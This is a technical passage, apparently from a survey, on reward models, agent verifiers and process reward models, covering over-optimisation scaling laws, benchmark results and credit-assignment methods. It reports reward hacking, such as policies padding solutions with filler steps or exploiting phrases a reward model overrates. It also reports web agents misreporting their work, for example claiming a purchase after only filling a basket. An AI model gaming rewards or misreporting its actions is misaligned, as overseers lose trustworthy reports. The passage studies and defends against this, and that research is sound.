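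This is over-optimisation, and it appeared in the first experiments. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked how the gold score changed.

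They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the policy's usual one. For best-of-N it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With d = √KL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where α describes the initial gain and β the damage. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls from there. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. That is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because d grows only from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

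Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall. If a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the real share of any apparent gain is

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

With equal variances, half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality, so true quality keeps rising with the proxy score. It would fall only with some other kind of error, such as the overrated attempts in the invented example.

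Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the amount of training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and selection may use a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

Once the KL from selection exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, stronger selection gains nothing more from the data and risks over-optimisation. In best-of-N, KL is close to log N − 1, so the useful N grows as a power of M. An N that suits a well-trained reward model may therefore be far too large for one trained on little data. The gain grows very slowly with M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

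They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, but for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. As in the 2022 experiments, no human judged the responses.

The simplest remedy is to try different values of N on labelled tasks and use the one that performs best. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when the aim is to win comparisons against other responses. Too large an N can still hurt performance, so the paper adds a penalty for responses too far from what the policy usually writes. With this penalty, its guarantee no longer worsens as N grows.

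Another remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks an attempt at random, favouring those with higher scores. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the score, and ensembles combine several reward models. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, but the eight judges of maths answers often made the same ones.

### Judging what an agent has done

A program can check a maths solution by comparing its final answer with a key. A web agent's attempt is harder to check because the record consists of dozens of screenshots, a list of clicks and the agent's own account of what happened, which may be wrong.

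*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested how well automatic judges identify successful attempts. Experts labelled 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks. The most precise of the 12 language-model judges was based on GPT-4o. Of the attempts it accepted, 69.8% had succeeded, and it accepted 83% of all successful attempts.

The benchmarks' own hand-written rules had the opposite fault, accepting only 56% of successes, though their precision was 83.8%. For a question about which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine, one rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because the rule required the name alone.

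Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. One agent opened the wrong product page and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the basket, and the judge described this as a purchase.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, designed a judge, the Universal Verifier, around such failures. It works roughly as follows:

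1. A language model writes a list of scoring criteria from the task alone. It doesn't see the attempt, because a model that does tends to write criteria to fit what the agent did.
2. The verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each.
3. It scores the criteria once from the agent's actions and text, then again with the screenshots. Where they conflict, the screenshots prevail.
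4. It looks separately for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the basket.
5. It gives a process score and an outcome verdict.

The process score for a whole attempt is the number of points earned divided by the number available. Criteria whose conditions don't arise are left out of both numbers. Each criterion is scored independently, so an agent doesn't lose points repeatedly for one early mistake. The outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that meets a login wall and reports it clearly can have a full process score and a failed outcome. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their improvement to better criteria.

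They compared the verifier with two earlier judges on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. The table covers outcomes.

| Judge and underlying model | In-house: κ | In-house: failures accepted | In-house: successes rejected | Browserbase: κ | Browserbase: failures accepted | Browserbase: successes rejected |
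|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

On process, the Universal Verifier's κ was 0.59 on the in-house set and 0.43 on the other, with false-positive rates of 4% and 20%.

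Much of the drop in false positives comes from the newer model, since WebVoyager's rate falls from 45% to 10% with GPT-5.2. But with that model the older judges reject many more in-house successes, and the Universal Verifier still agrees better with people when all three use the same model. It also does more work, making 65 model calls for one typical attempt with 47 screenshots.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but for outcomes this depends on which labels are used. The Browserbase figures in the table use labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. On the annotators' earlier, independent labels, κ was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. The verifier also rejected 62% of the attempts that those earlier labels marked as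 successes.

Some of the later changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had marked an agent as successful when it found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. But 31 of the 34 changed verdicts went from success to failure, and people who have just read a confident explanation may defer to it. The in-house labels avoid this problem, but the developers tuned the verifier against them. The process result is more reliable, because κ was also 0.43 on the independent labels, within the range of 0.36 to 0.45 for agreement between annotators.

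*AgentRewardBench* reports precision, which has to be converted to a false-positive rate for comparison with these results. About 27% of its attempts succeeded, so the GPT-4o judge's 69.8% precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of roughly 13%. The Universal Verifier's rates of 1% and 8% are better, but by less than the comparison with WebVoyager's original 45% and 60% suggests. A judge with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about many of the attempts it accepts if the agent rarely succeeds. The Universal Verifier's precision was about 99% on the in-house set, where more than half of the attempts succeeded, but only about 60% on the Browserbase set, where about one in six did.

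The stricter verdicts also lower benchmark scores. A GPT-5 agent scores 90.6% on WebVoyager under the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% under the Universal Verifier. Human labels can vary too. An expert on Rosset's team rechecked 30 attempts that *AgentRewardBench* counts as successes and judged 8 of them failures under the team's guidelines. In one of the 8, the user had asked for an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

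## Scoring each step with a process reward model

An outcome score comes only at the end of an attempt and doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. A process reward model scores every step, but researchers have trained such models to predict three different things that are easy to confuse.

### Three possible targets

A step score can estimate whether the step is correct, how likely success is after it (a value), or how much the step changed that likelihood (an advantage). Suppose a policy has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20 and starts with a 0.70 chance of success. It writes four steps (the probabilities are invented):

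| Step | Correct? | Value afterwards | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Add them in order: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6." | Yes | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 2. "Pairing is quicker: 1 + 20, 2 + 19 and so on, each making 21." | Yes | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| 3. "That makes 20 pairs." | No | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 4. "No, 20 numbers make 10 pairs, so the sum is 210." | Yes | 1.00 | +0.40 |

Step 1 is correct, but it commits the policy to a long addition in which it often makes mistakes. Step 3 is wrong, but the policy corrects the error often enough that it is still more likely to reach the right answer than it was after step 1. Step 1 therefore gets a higher correctness score than step 3 but a lower value. The change in value is negative for both steps.

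Finding mistakes requires scoring each step for correctness. Choosing which state a search should continue from requires values, and credit assignment requires advantages. Values and advantages give the same ranking of next steps from a single state, because all the candidates share a starting value.

### Labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of step labels with outcome labels in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Each step's label therefore describes the whole solution up to that point. In the addition example, step 4 would count as incorrect even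 though it repairs the error.

This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. When a 70-billion-parameter policy wrote 96 solutions per problem, weighting them by process scores gave a wrong answer on 14.1% of problems, compared with 14.8% for an outcome reward model and 22.3% for majority voting. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a reasoning error with the process model and 4.4% with the outcome model, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The process model also started from the outcome model's weights, so the experiment tested adding step labels to outcome labels, not replacing them.

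The outcome model had learned something close to step checking. Its scores for partial solutions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Perhaps checking the steps is the easiest way to predict the answer to a short arithmetic problem. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their data.

Step labels made more difference on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used MATH, a set of competition problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. To make good use of their time, the researchers showed them solutions that the current process model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on about 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues report that their best process model solved 78%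 of a representative sample of test problems and clearly outperformed outcome supervision.

The large-scale comparison did not isolate the effect of the kind of label, because the two models also trained on different solutions. The outcome model learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set that had no solutions in common with PRM800K and was about ten times larger.

### Labels from rollouts

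Human labels on this scale are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with rollouts. A second model, the completer, continues each partial solution eight times. If any continuation reaches the known answer, the last step of the partial solution gets a positive label. The label is therefore a rough estimate of the value, and the paper defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer.

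To check the labels, the researchers annotated 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations, 86% of the automatic labels matched the manual ones. More continuations reduced the agreement, since a completer with enough tries will recover from a wrong step. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer gave much worse ones when its training data didn't include the problems it had to label.

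Even so, the scores were useful for choosing among 256 solutions. With LLaMA2-70B as the policy, the process model reached 93.2% on grade-school maths and 44.5% on competition maths, compared with 91.8% and 40.4% for an outcome model. The process model also beat one trained on PRM800K on the competition problems. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's labels describing GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they tested.

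### Why rollout labels mislead, and what a judge adds

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, applied the Math-Shepherd method on a larger scale, with disappointing results. They then compared sources of labels on two tests. The first was best-of-8 selection on seven maths benchmarks. The second was ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in each of about 3,400 solutions or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

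| Source of step labels | Labelled samples | Best-of-8, % | ProcessBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter judge, same data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Training on human labels gave the best results for finding errors, although it used the least data. Rollout labels on the team's own data gave the highest best-of-8 score but were well behind on ProcessBench. The best-of-8 differences were small, and majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all four models.

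Rollout labels can be wrong because the model completing the solution may recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the reward model trained on the team's rollouts found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and reported errors in 46% of correct ones.

Best-of-8 partly hides these faults because it counts only final answers. Some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues found by hand-checking that these become more common as problems get harder. A model that overlooks the flaw still gets credit for selecting the right answer, while a strict step checker may reject the solution and score lower. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer but a flawed step. The original Math-Shepherd model located the error in 14% of them on average, and a model trained on PRM800K in 38%.

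To fix this, the team also had a judge mark the steps, and kept a solution only if the judge's labels and the rollout labels put the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data. A model trained on it performed as well as one trained on all the judge's labels and clearly better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

If rollouts have to be used to judge whether a step is correct, it works best to label the step correct when at least one continuation succeeds. Requiring more than one success out of eight lowered performance on both tests. A correct step in a hard problem might have a value of only 0.2, but at least one of eight continuations would still succeed 83% of the time. This rule would therefore usually label the step correct, while a soft label of 0.2 would make it seem incorrect. Hard labels also beat soft ones by a wide margin once the team had filtered the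 data. If the goal is to estimate a step's value instead, the soft label is the right target.

*Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the sources differently for scientific problems that need tools. A step immediately gets a negative label if its code crashes or its search returns nothing. The remaining steps need a large enough share of successful rollouts. During these rollouts, a judge also checks the choice of tool, its arguments and the use of its output.

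### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Another approach needs no step labels at all. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an ordinary outcome reward model but define its score through two language models. If π_ref is a fixed reference model and π_θ is a copy in training, the score of a finished solution y is

r(y) = β · log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) )

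where β sets the scale. Training raises this score for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the score splits into parts, and the part belonging to step t is

rₜ = β · Σ log( π_θ(yᵢ | earlier text) / π_ref(yᵢ | earlier text) ), summed over the tokens yᵢ in step t

A step scores well if the trained model finds it more likely than the reference does. Adding up the parts so far gives qₜ, which satisfies

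qₜ = β · log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

with the average taken over the reference model's continuations. So qₜ is a kind of value, and rₜ, its change over one step, is a kind of advantage. For large β, qₜ approaches the average final score, like a soft rollout label. For small β, it approaches the best final score, like a hard one. If r were 1 for a quarter of the continuations and 0 for the rest, qₜ would be 0.36 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 0.05, the setting in the experiments.

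The equation holds for any pair of language models, even two that cannot do mathematics, because exp(r/β) is the ratio of their probabilities. It ensures that the step scores are consistent with the model's own outcome scores, but the accuracy of both depends on the training.

The best version of the new method averaged 50.4% in best-of-N selection on MATH problems, compared with 47.8% for a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on the same solutions. The untrained reference model, used alone as a scorer, reached 45.8%. Labeling and training for Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation as the version of the new method that used the least, which scored 48.4%. Further training on step labels from rollouts did not improve the results.

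These tests measured how well the models select among solutions, not how well they find errors in individual steps. The Qwen team later tried two 7-billion-parameter models built this way, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, which tests error-finding. That is roughly the same as the original Math-Shepherd model. In best-of-8 selection, they also scored more than four points below majority voting. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other methods that avoid the need for step labels, for instance by guessing them from the final answer. For all of these methods, too, there is the question of whether the resulting model can find errors as well as select solutions.

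### A step signal left over from ordinary training

For agents, even the outcome training may be unnecessary. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that developers have often already run reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best possible policy π* under that objective satisfies

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( A*(s, a) / β )

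and rearranging it gives

A*(s, a) = β · log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

The advantage of each token is therefore available from two sets of weights that may both be public, such as a finished model and its base version. If training raised the probability of a token from 0.2 to 0.4, the log-ratio is +0.69, and if it cut the probability to 0.05, the log-ratio is −1.39. The result holds even when tool replies are random, a case in which the log-ratio no longer equals the reward. (This advantage includes the penalty, so it doesn't average to zero over the policy's actions as the ordinary one does.)

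Oh and colleagues used the signal to pick one of eight attempts on four agent benchmarks. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Way of choosing | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best of three trained reward models | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Log-ratio of finished and base model | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| At least one of eight succeeded | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The log-ratio achieved about half of the possible improvement. The gain over always taking the most probable action came entirely from two benchmarks, a simulated shop and an airline service desk. On the other two, taking the most probable action did as well or better.

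The signal also helped predict which attempts would succeed. In the airline tasks, of which there were only 50, it was more accurate than a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge for three of four policies and about equal for the fourth. In a retail version, the judge was much more accurate for three of the four.

The theory assumes a fully optimised policy, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody outside the developers can check this. Their extension to training without an explicit penalty is also weaker than the main result, because it assumes that clipping keeps the policy close to the original reference. PPO's clipping compares the policy only with the one that produced the latest batch, so many small changes can add up to a large one.

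The choice of reference model also matters. In a controlled test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, scoring with the true starting model always picked a successful attempt out of 128. Scoring with an earlier base model beat random choice by only 4.1 points. People who use released weights usually have to rely on an earlier base model, because companies seldom publish the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began.

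### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N needs a single number per attempt. For steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, the common rules give very different ones.

| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | One bad step ruins the attempt |
| Product | 0.31 | Each score is the chance that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are |
| Last score | 0.95 | Each score is a value, so the last one takes account of everything before it |
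| Average | 0.79 | Good steps can make up for a bad one |

Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions. Ten steps scored 0.9 each give 0.35, barely more than the four-step solution with one doubtful step, and twelve give 0.28, which is less. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate probabilities, because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. But if the model simply gives 0.9 to any sound step, the product lowers a policy's score for writing out the same work in smaller steps.

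Multiplying values makes no sense, because each value already includes the doubt about all later steps. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in best-of-8 tests, where the last score worked best for models trained on rollout labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or judges. But at the last step nothing is left to roll out, so the rollout label is just the outcome, and using only the last score turns the process model into an outcome reward model. Some models behave like outcome reward models even when the scores are combined in other ways. In four of the open models they examined, the lowest score fell on the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

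Adding up advantages runs into the same problem. The sum equals the final value minus the starting value, and every attempt at a task has the same starting value, so the sum ranks attempts exactly as the final value does. Yuan and colleagues instead used the minimum, which scores each attempt by its most damaging step. For agents, Oh and colleagues selected attempts well by averaging over the tokens in each step and taking the minimum over steps, but they predicted success better with the maximum over tokens and the average over steps. They picked the best rule for each task, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, although a single fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

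Both the minimum and the product also punish an attempt for a mistake that it later repairs, and current reasoning models repair mistakes all the time. Human labels offer little help, since PRM800K's annotation stops at the first error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, deal with this by predicting two probabilities for each step. One, αₜ, is the chance that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and the other, βₜ, is the chance that it repairs reasoning that was not. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

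pₜ = pₜ₋₁ · (1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) · βₜ

If p starts at 1, a step with α = 0.9 lowers it to 0.1. If the next step has α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, p rises to 0.82. When β is always zero, the formula reduces to the product of the chances that each step is sound, so the product rule is the special case in which nothing is ever repaired.

Since the final p should match the outcome, the method can learn from plentiful outcome labels as well as scarce step labels. It used a fifth of PRM800K and outperformed the Qwen team's process model by an average of 5.6% in beam search, though part of the gain may come from its newer base model.

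### How well these models find errors

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that most of the first process reward models tested on ProcessBench did badly on problems harder than those in their training sets, and worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. In January 2025, the Qwen team improved on these results by filtering its training data. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 and its 72-billion-parameter model 78.3, compared with 61.9 for a prompted GPT-4o. But o1-mini, an early reasoning model with no special training as a grader, scored 87.9. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes PRMBench, which also labels the type of each error, such as a redundant step or an unsound one.

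*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use tools, where many steps are neither right nor wrong, unlike most steps in mathematics. The benchmark has 1,000 attempts by five models at question answering, web research, tool-calling and customer-service tasks, with human labels on 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as following a valid link to a missing page, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects it.

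Two experts labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see suggestions from three language models, which might have made them agree more often. A separate group that worked without suggestions matched the final labels on 84% of steps, so any such effect seems modest.

The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and identified the first error, or its absence, in 65.8% of attempts. The benchmark's statistics imply that marking every step +1 would label about 63% of them correctly, and most of the open models scored below that.

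The hardest distinction was between neutral steps and the other two kinds. Both models that the researchers examined closely gave +1 too readily, often mistaking neutral steps for useful ones. Whether a search was worthwhile may become clear only several steps later, when the agent does or doesn't use what it found. Finding the first error was harder than labelling steps in general, because an early mistake causes later ones that are easier to recognise.

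*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test. Each of its 984 cases gives a task history and two possible tool calls, one right and one plausible but wrong, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Scorer | Average, % | File and function tasks (BFCL), % |
|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO, 4 billion parameters, trained for this task | 78.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.1 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.4 | 44.1 |
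| Qwen3-14B | 63.0 | 35.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 50.9 | 53.0 |

Process reward models for mathematics performed close to chance on tool calls, so their skill at checking calculations did not carry over. The small specialised model ranked first only because of its score on BFCL, and it had trained on other BFCL cases. On the other three sources it averaged 76%, while GPT-5 and Claude Haiku averaged about 85%.

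These calls are hard to judge because a wrong call can match what the user wants but break a rule of the tool. In one BFCL case, a user wants some files copied, and the wrong call passes their full paths to a copy command that works only inside the current folder. The right call changes folder first. Scores below 50% are still suspicious, especially since GPT-5 and Claude Haiku helped to verify the labels. Some of these scores may reflect the form of the question or faulty labels. Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-5-Mini judged ordinary scientific reasoning fairly well but was much less accurate on steps with tool calls.

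### When step scores help to choose an attempt

The table compares accuracy, in per cent, when outcome scores, step scores or a majority vote choose among the same attempts.

| Study | Task and number of attempts | Vote | Outcome score | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school maths, 96 | 77.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Grade-school maths, 256 | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
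| Wang, Li and colleagues | Competition maths, 256 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven maths benchmarks, 8 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Fan and colleagues | GAIA web research, 8 | 49.1 | 56.6 | 54.7 |

Step scores were clearly better only on competition maths, where solutions are longer and a single score has to cover more steps. The Qwen team's process and outcome models, each with 72 billion parameters, were almost equally good at selecting solutions, even though the outcome model scored just 38.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors. Locating errors evidently helps little when the only task is to pick a correct final answer.

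A step scorer can also be too weak for the policy it scores. After Wang, Li and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning, choosing answers by their step scores gave 41.1% accuracy on competition maths, compared with 42.3% for a simple majority vote. Weighting the votes by the scores gave 43.5%. In a separate comparison, using small reward models to choose among a large policy's answers gave worse results than voting.

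On GAIA, combining outcome and step scores worked better than using either alone. The figures in the table use DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning as the judge. Its accuracy rose to 64.2% when it first kept the attempts it judged successful and then chose among them by their step scores. All five judges did better with this combination than with outcome verdicts alone. The percentages fit a test of 53 tasks, so DeepSeek's gain is only four tasks. The outcome verdict was also just yes or no, and when it was used alone, the first accepted attempt was chosen. A graded outcome score might have separated the accepted attempts as well as the step scores did.

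An agent's share of correct steps can be misleading. The weakest policy in *AgentProcessBench* had a fairly high share because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes. Using a poor step scorer can also be worse than using none. When Li and colleagues used various models to choose among eight candidates on two of their tool benchmarks, the models that had scored below 50% on *ToolPRMBench* often lowered the agent's success rate.

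## Using model-made rewards to train a policy

A score that is good enough for choosing among attempts can still fail as a training reward. Best-of-N picks from what the policy would write anyway, so an error in the scorer matters only if one of the N attempts triggers it. Training changes the policy over thousands of updates to make high-scoring attempts more likely, including those that score highly by mistake.

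In an invented example, one attempt in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model give it a score of 1, and all other attempts score 0.5. Best-of-8 sampling draws the phrase about 0.08% of the time. Full training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy multiplies each attempt's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, this factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times larger for attempts with the phrase than for the others, so the phrase ends up in 69% of attempts. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

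### Adding up step scores

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards, but adding up a process reward model's step scores can favour long solutions over correct ones. A correct three-step solution with scores of 0.95 gets a total of 2.85, while ten filler steps such as "Let us consider the problem carefully", scored 0.9 each, get 9 without answering the question. This can happen even when the model scores each step correctly, because the filler contains no errors and every extra step adds to the total. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this a structural bias, because a few high-scoring steps can make up for incorrect ones.

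Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, show how this happens in a real training example. A policy wrote three preliminary thinking steps and six solution steps, and went wrong at the fifth step. The process reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. But when each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later scores, the three thinking steps received +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and the first wrong step received −1.07. Training on these numbers teaches the policy to think without attempting the solution.

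Their remedy, PURE, takes the minimum instead of the sum. If w is the step with the lowest score in an attempt of n steps, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

For the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, the first three steps each get 0.4 and the last gets 0. The filler attempt now earns 0.9 and the correct solution 0.95, so the order is right, if only just. Existing training programs can keep adding up rewards if they first replace each score with

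rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step. In the nine-step example with T = 1, every step gets negative credit, from −0.14 for the first step to −0.32 for the first wrong step.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Training collapsed at the start when they summed the step scores. When they used the minimum step score instead, step scores alone gave results comparable to those from checking final answers, in 30% of the training steps. Their best 7-billion-parameter model also used a 10% share of checked answers and averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks.

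The minimum has its own weakness because adding a step can never raise it. One unobjectionable sentence scored 0.97 therefore beats the full solution at 0.95. Cheng and colleagues encountered policies that wrote a single step, or none, and changed how they calculated the baseline to prevent the single-step case. The answer checker also wrongly accepted some long, repetitive attempts, which could make training collapse within five updates.

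### Rewarding progress

Another remedy is to reward each step by the change in the estimated chance of success, V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), which is how VinePPO scores steps. If the chance starts at 0.4 and ten filler steps leave it there, they earn nothing. A correct solution that raises it to 1 earns 0.6 in total, however many steps it takes. The rule also removes the incentive to repeat actions in a loop. An agent that got 0.2 every time it picked up the mug could keep collecting reward by picking it up and putting it down, but under this rule it loses the same amount when it puts the mug down.

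This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the ordinary reward for each step

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an attempt with T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

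Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the potential of every final state is 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does in between. Every policy's expected return from that starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same even if the potentials are badly wrong.

The condition on final states is easy to break. It fails when a reward model also scores the finished attempt and no outside check replaces that score. With γ = 1, the step rewards then add up to V̂(s_T) − V̂(s₀). Padding still adds no reward, but the policy can gain by writing an ending the model overrates. The last value has to come from something more reliable than the model, such as a test or an answer key.

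The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. With γ = 1, the shaped rewards from step t to the end add up to R − Φ(sₜ), where R is the final reward. This is the formula for an advantage with Φ as the baseline, so a good potential reduces noise as a good critic does. Shaping doesn't help GRPO, which compares whole attempts at the same task, because it adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every attempt's total reward. As with a critic, errors in the potentials no longer cancel if training bootstraps.

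### Keeping the answer check in charge

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 but abandoned them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to tell whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling did not scale. They expected any learned reward model to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would take more computation and complicate the training process. They still considered process reward models useful for re-ranking answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

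Most later methods still check the final answer and add step scores as a supplement. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) addresses the retraining problem with a method called PRIME. PRIME uses the log-ratio step scores described in the previous section, which need only outcome labels. A program already labels every batch of attempts by checking the answers, so the reward model can learn from the same batch as the policy. PRIME then adds the advantage computed from the step scores to the advantage computed from the final answers.

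PRIME reached the same training reward as training on answers alone in about 40% of the steps, and finished 6.9% higher. A version with a frozen reward model did worse because the reward model became less accurate as the policy changed. Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods still depend heavily on true answers.

PROGRS, from Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the reward model fixed and limits its influence instead. Each attempt i gets a process score Sᵢ, roughly the average of its step scores with a deduction where neighbouring scores fluctuate. The method turns this into a bonus:

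- For a right answer, the bonus is Sᵢ.
- For a wrong answer, it is Sᵢ minus the average score of the wrong attempts in the same group.

The final advantage is the usual one from the answer check plus ω times the bonus, where ω is a weight.

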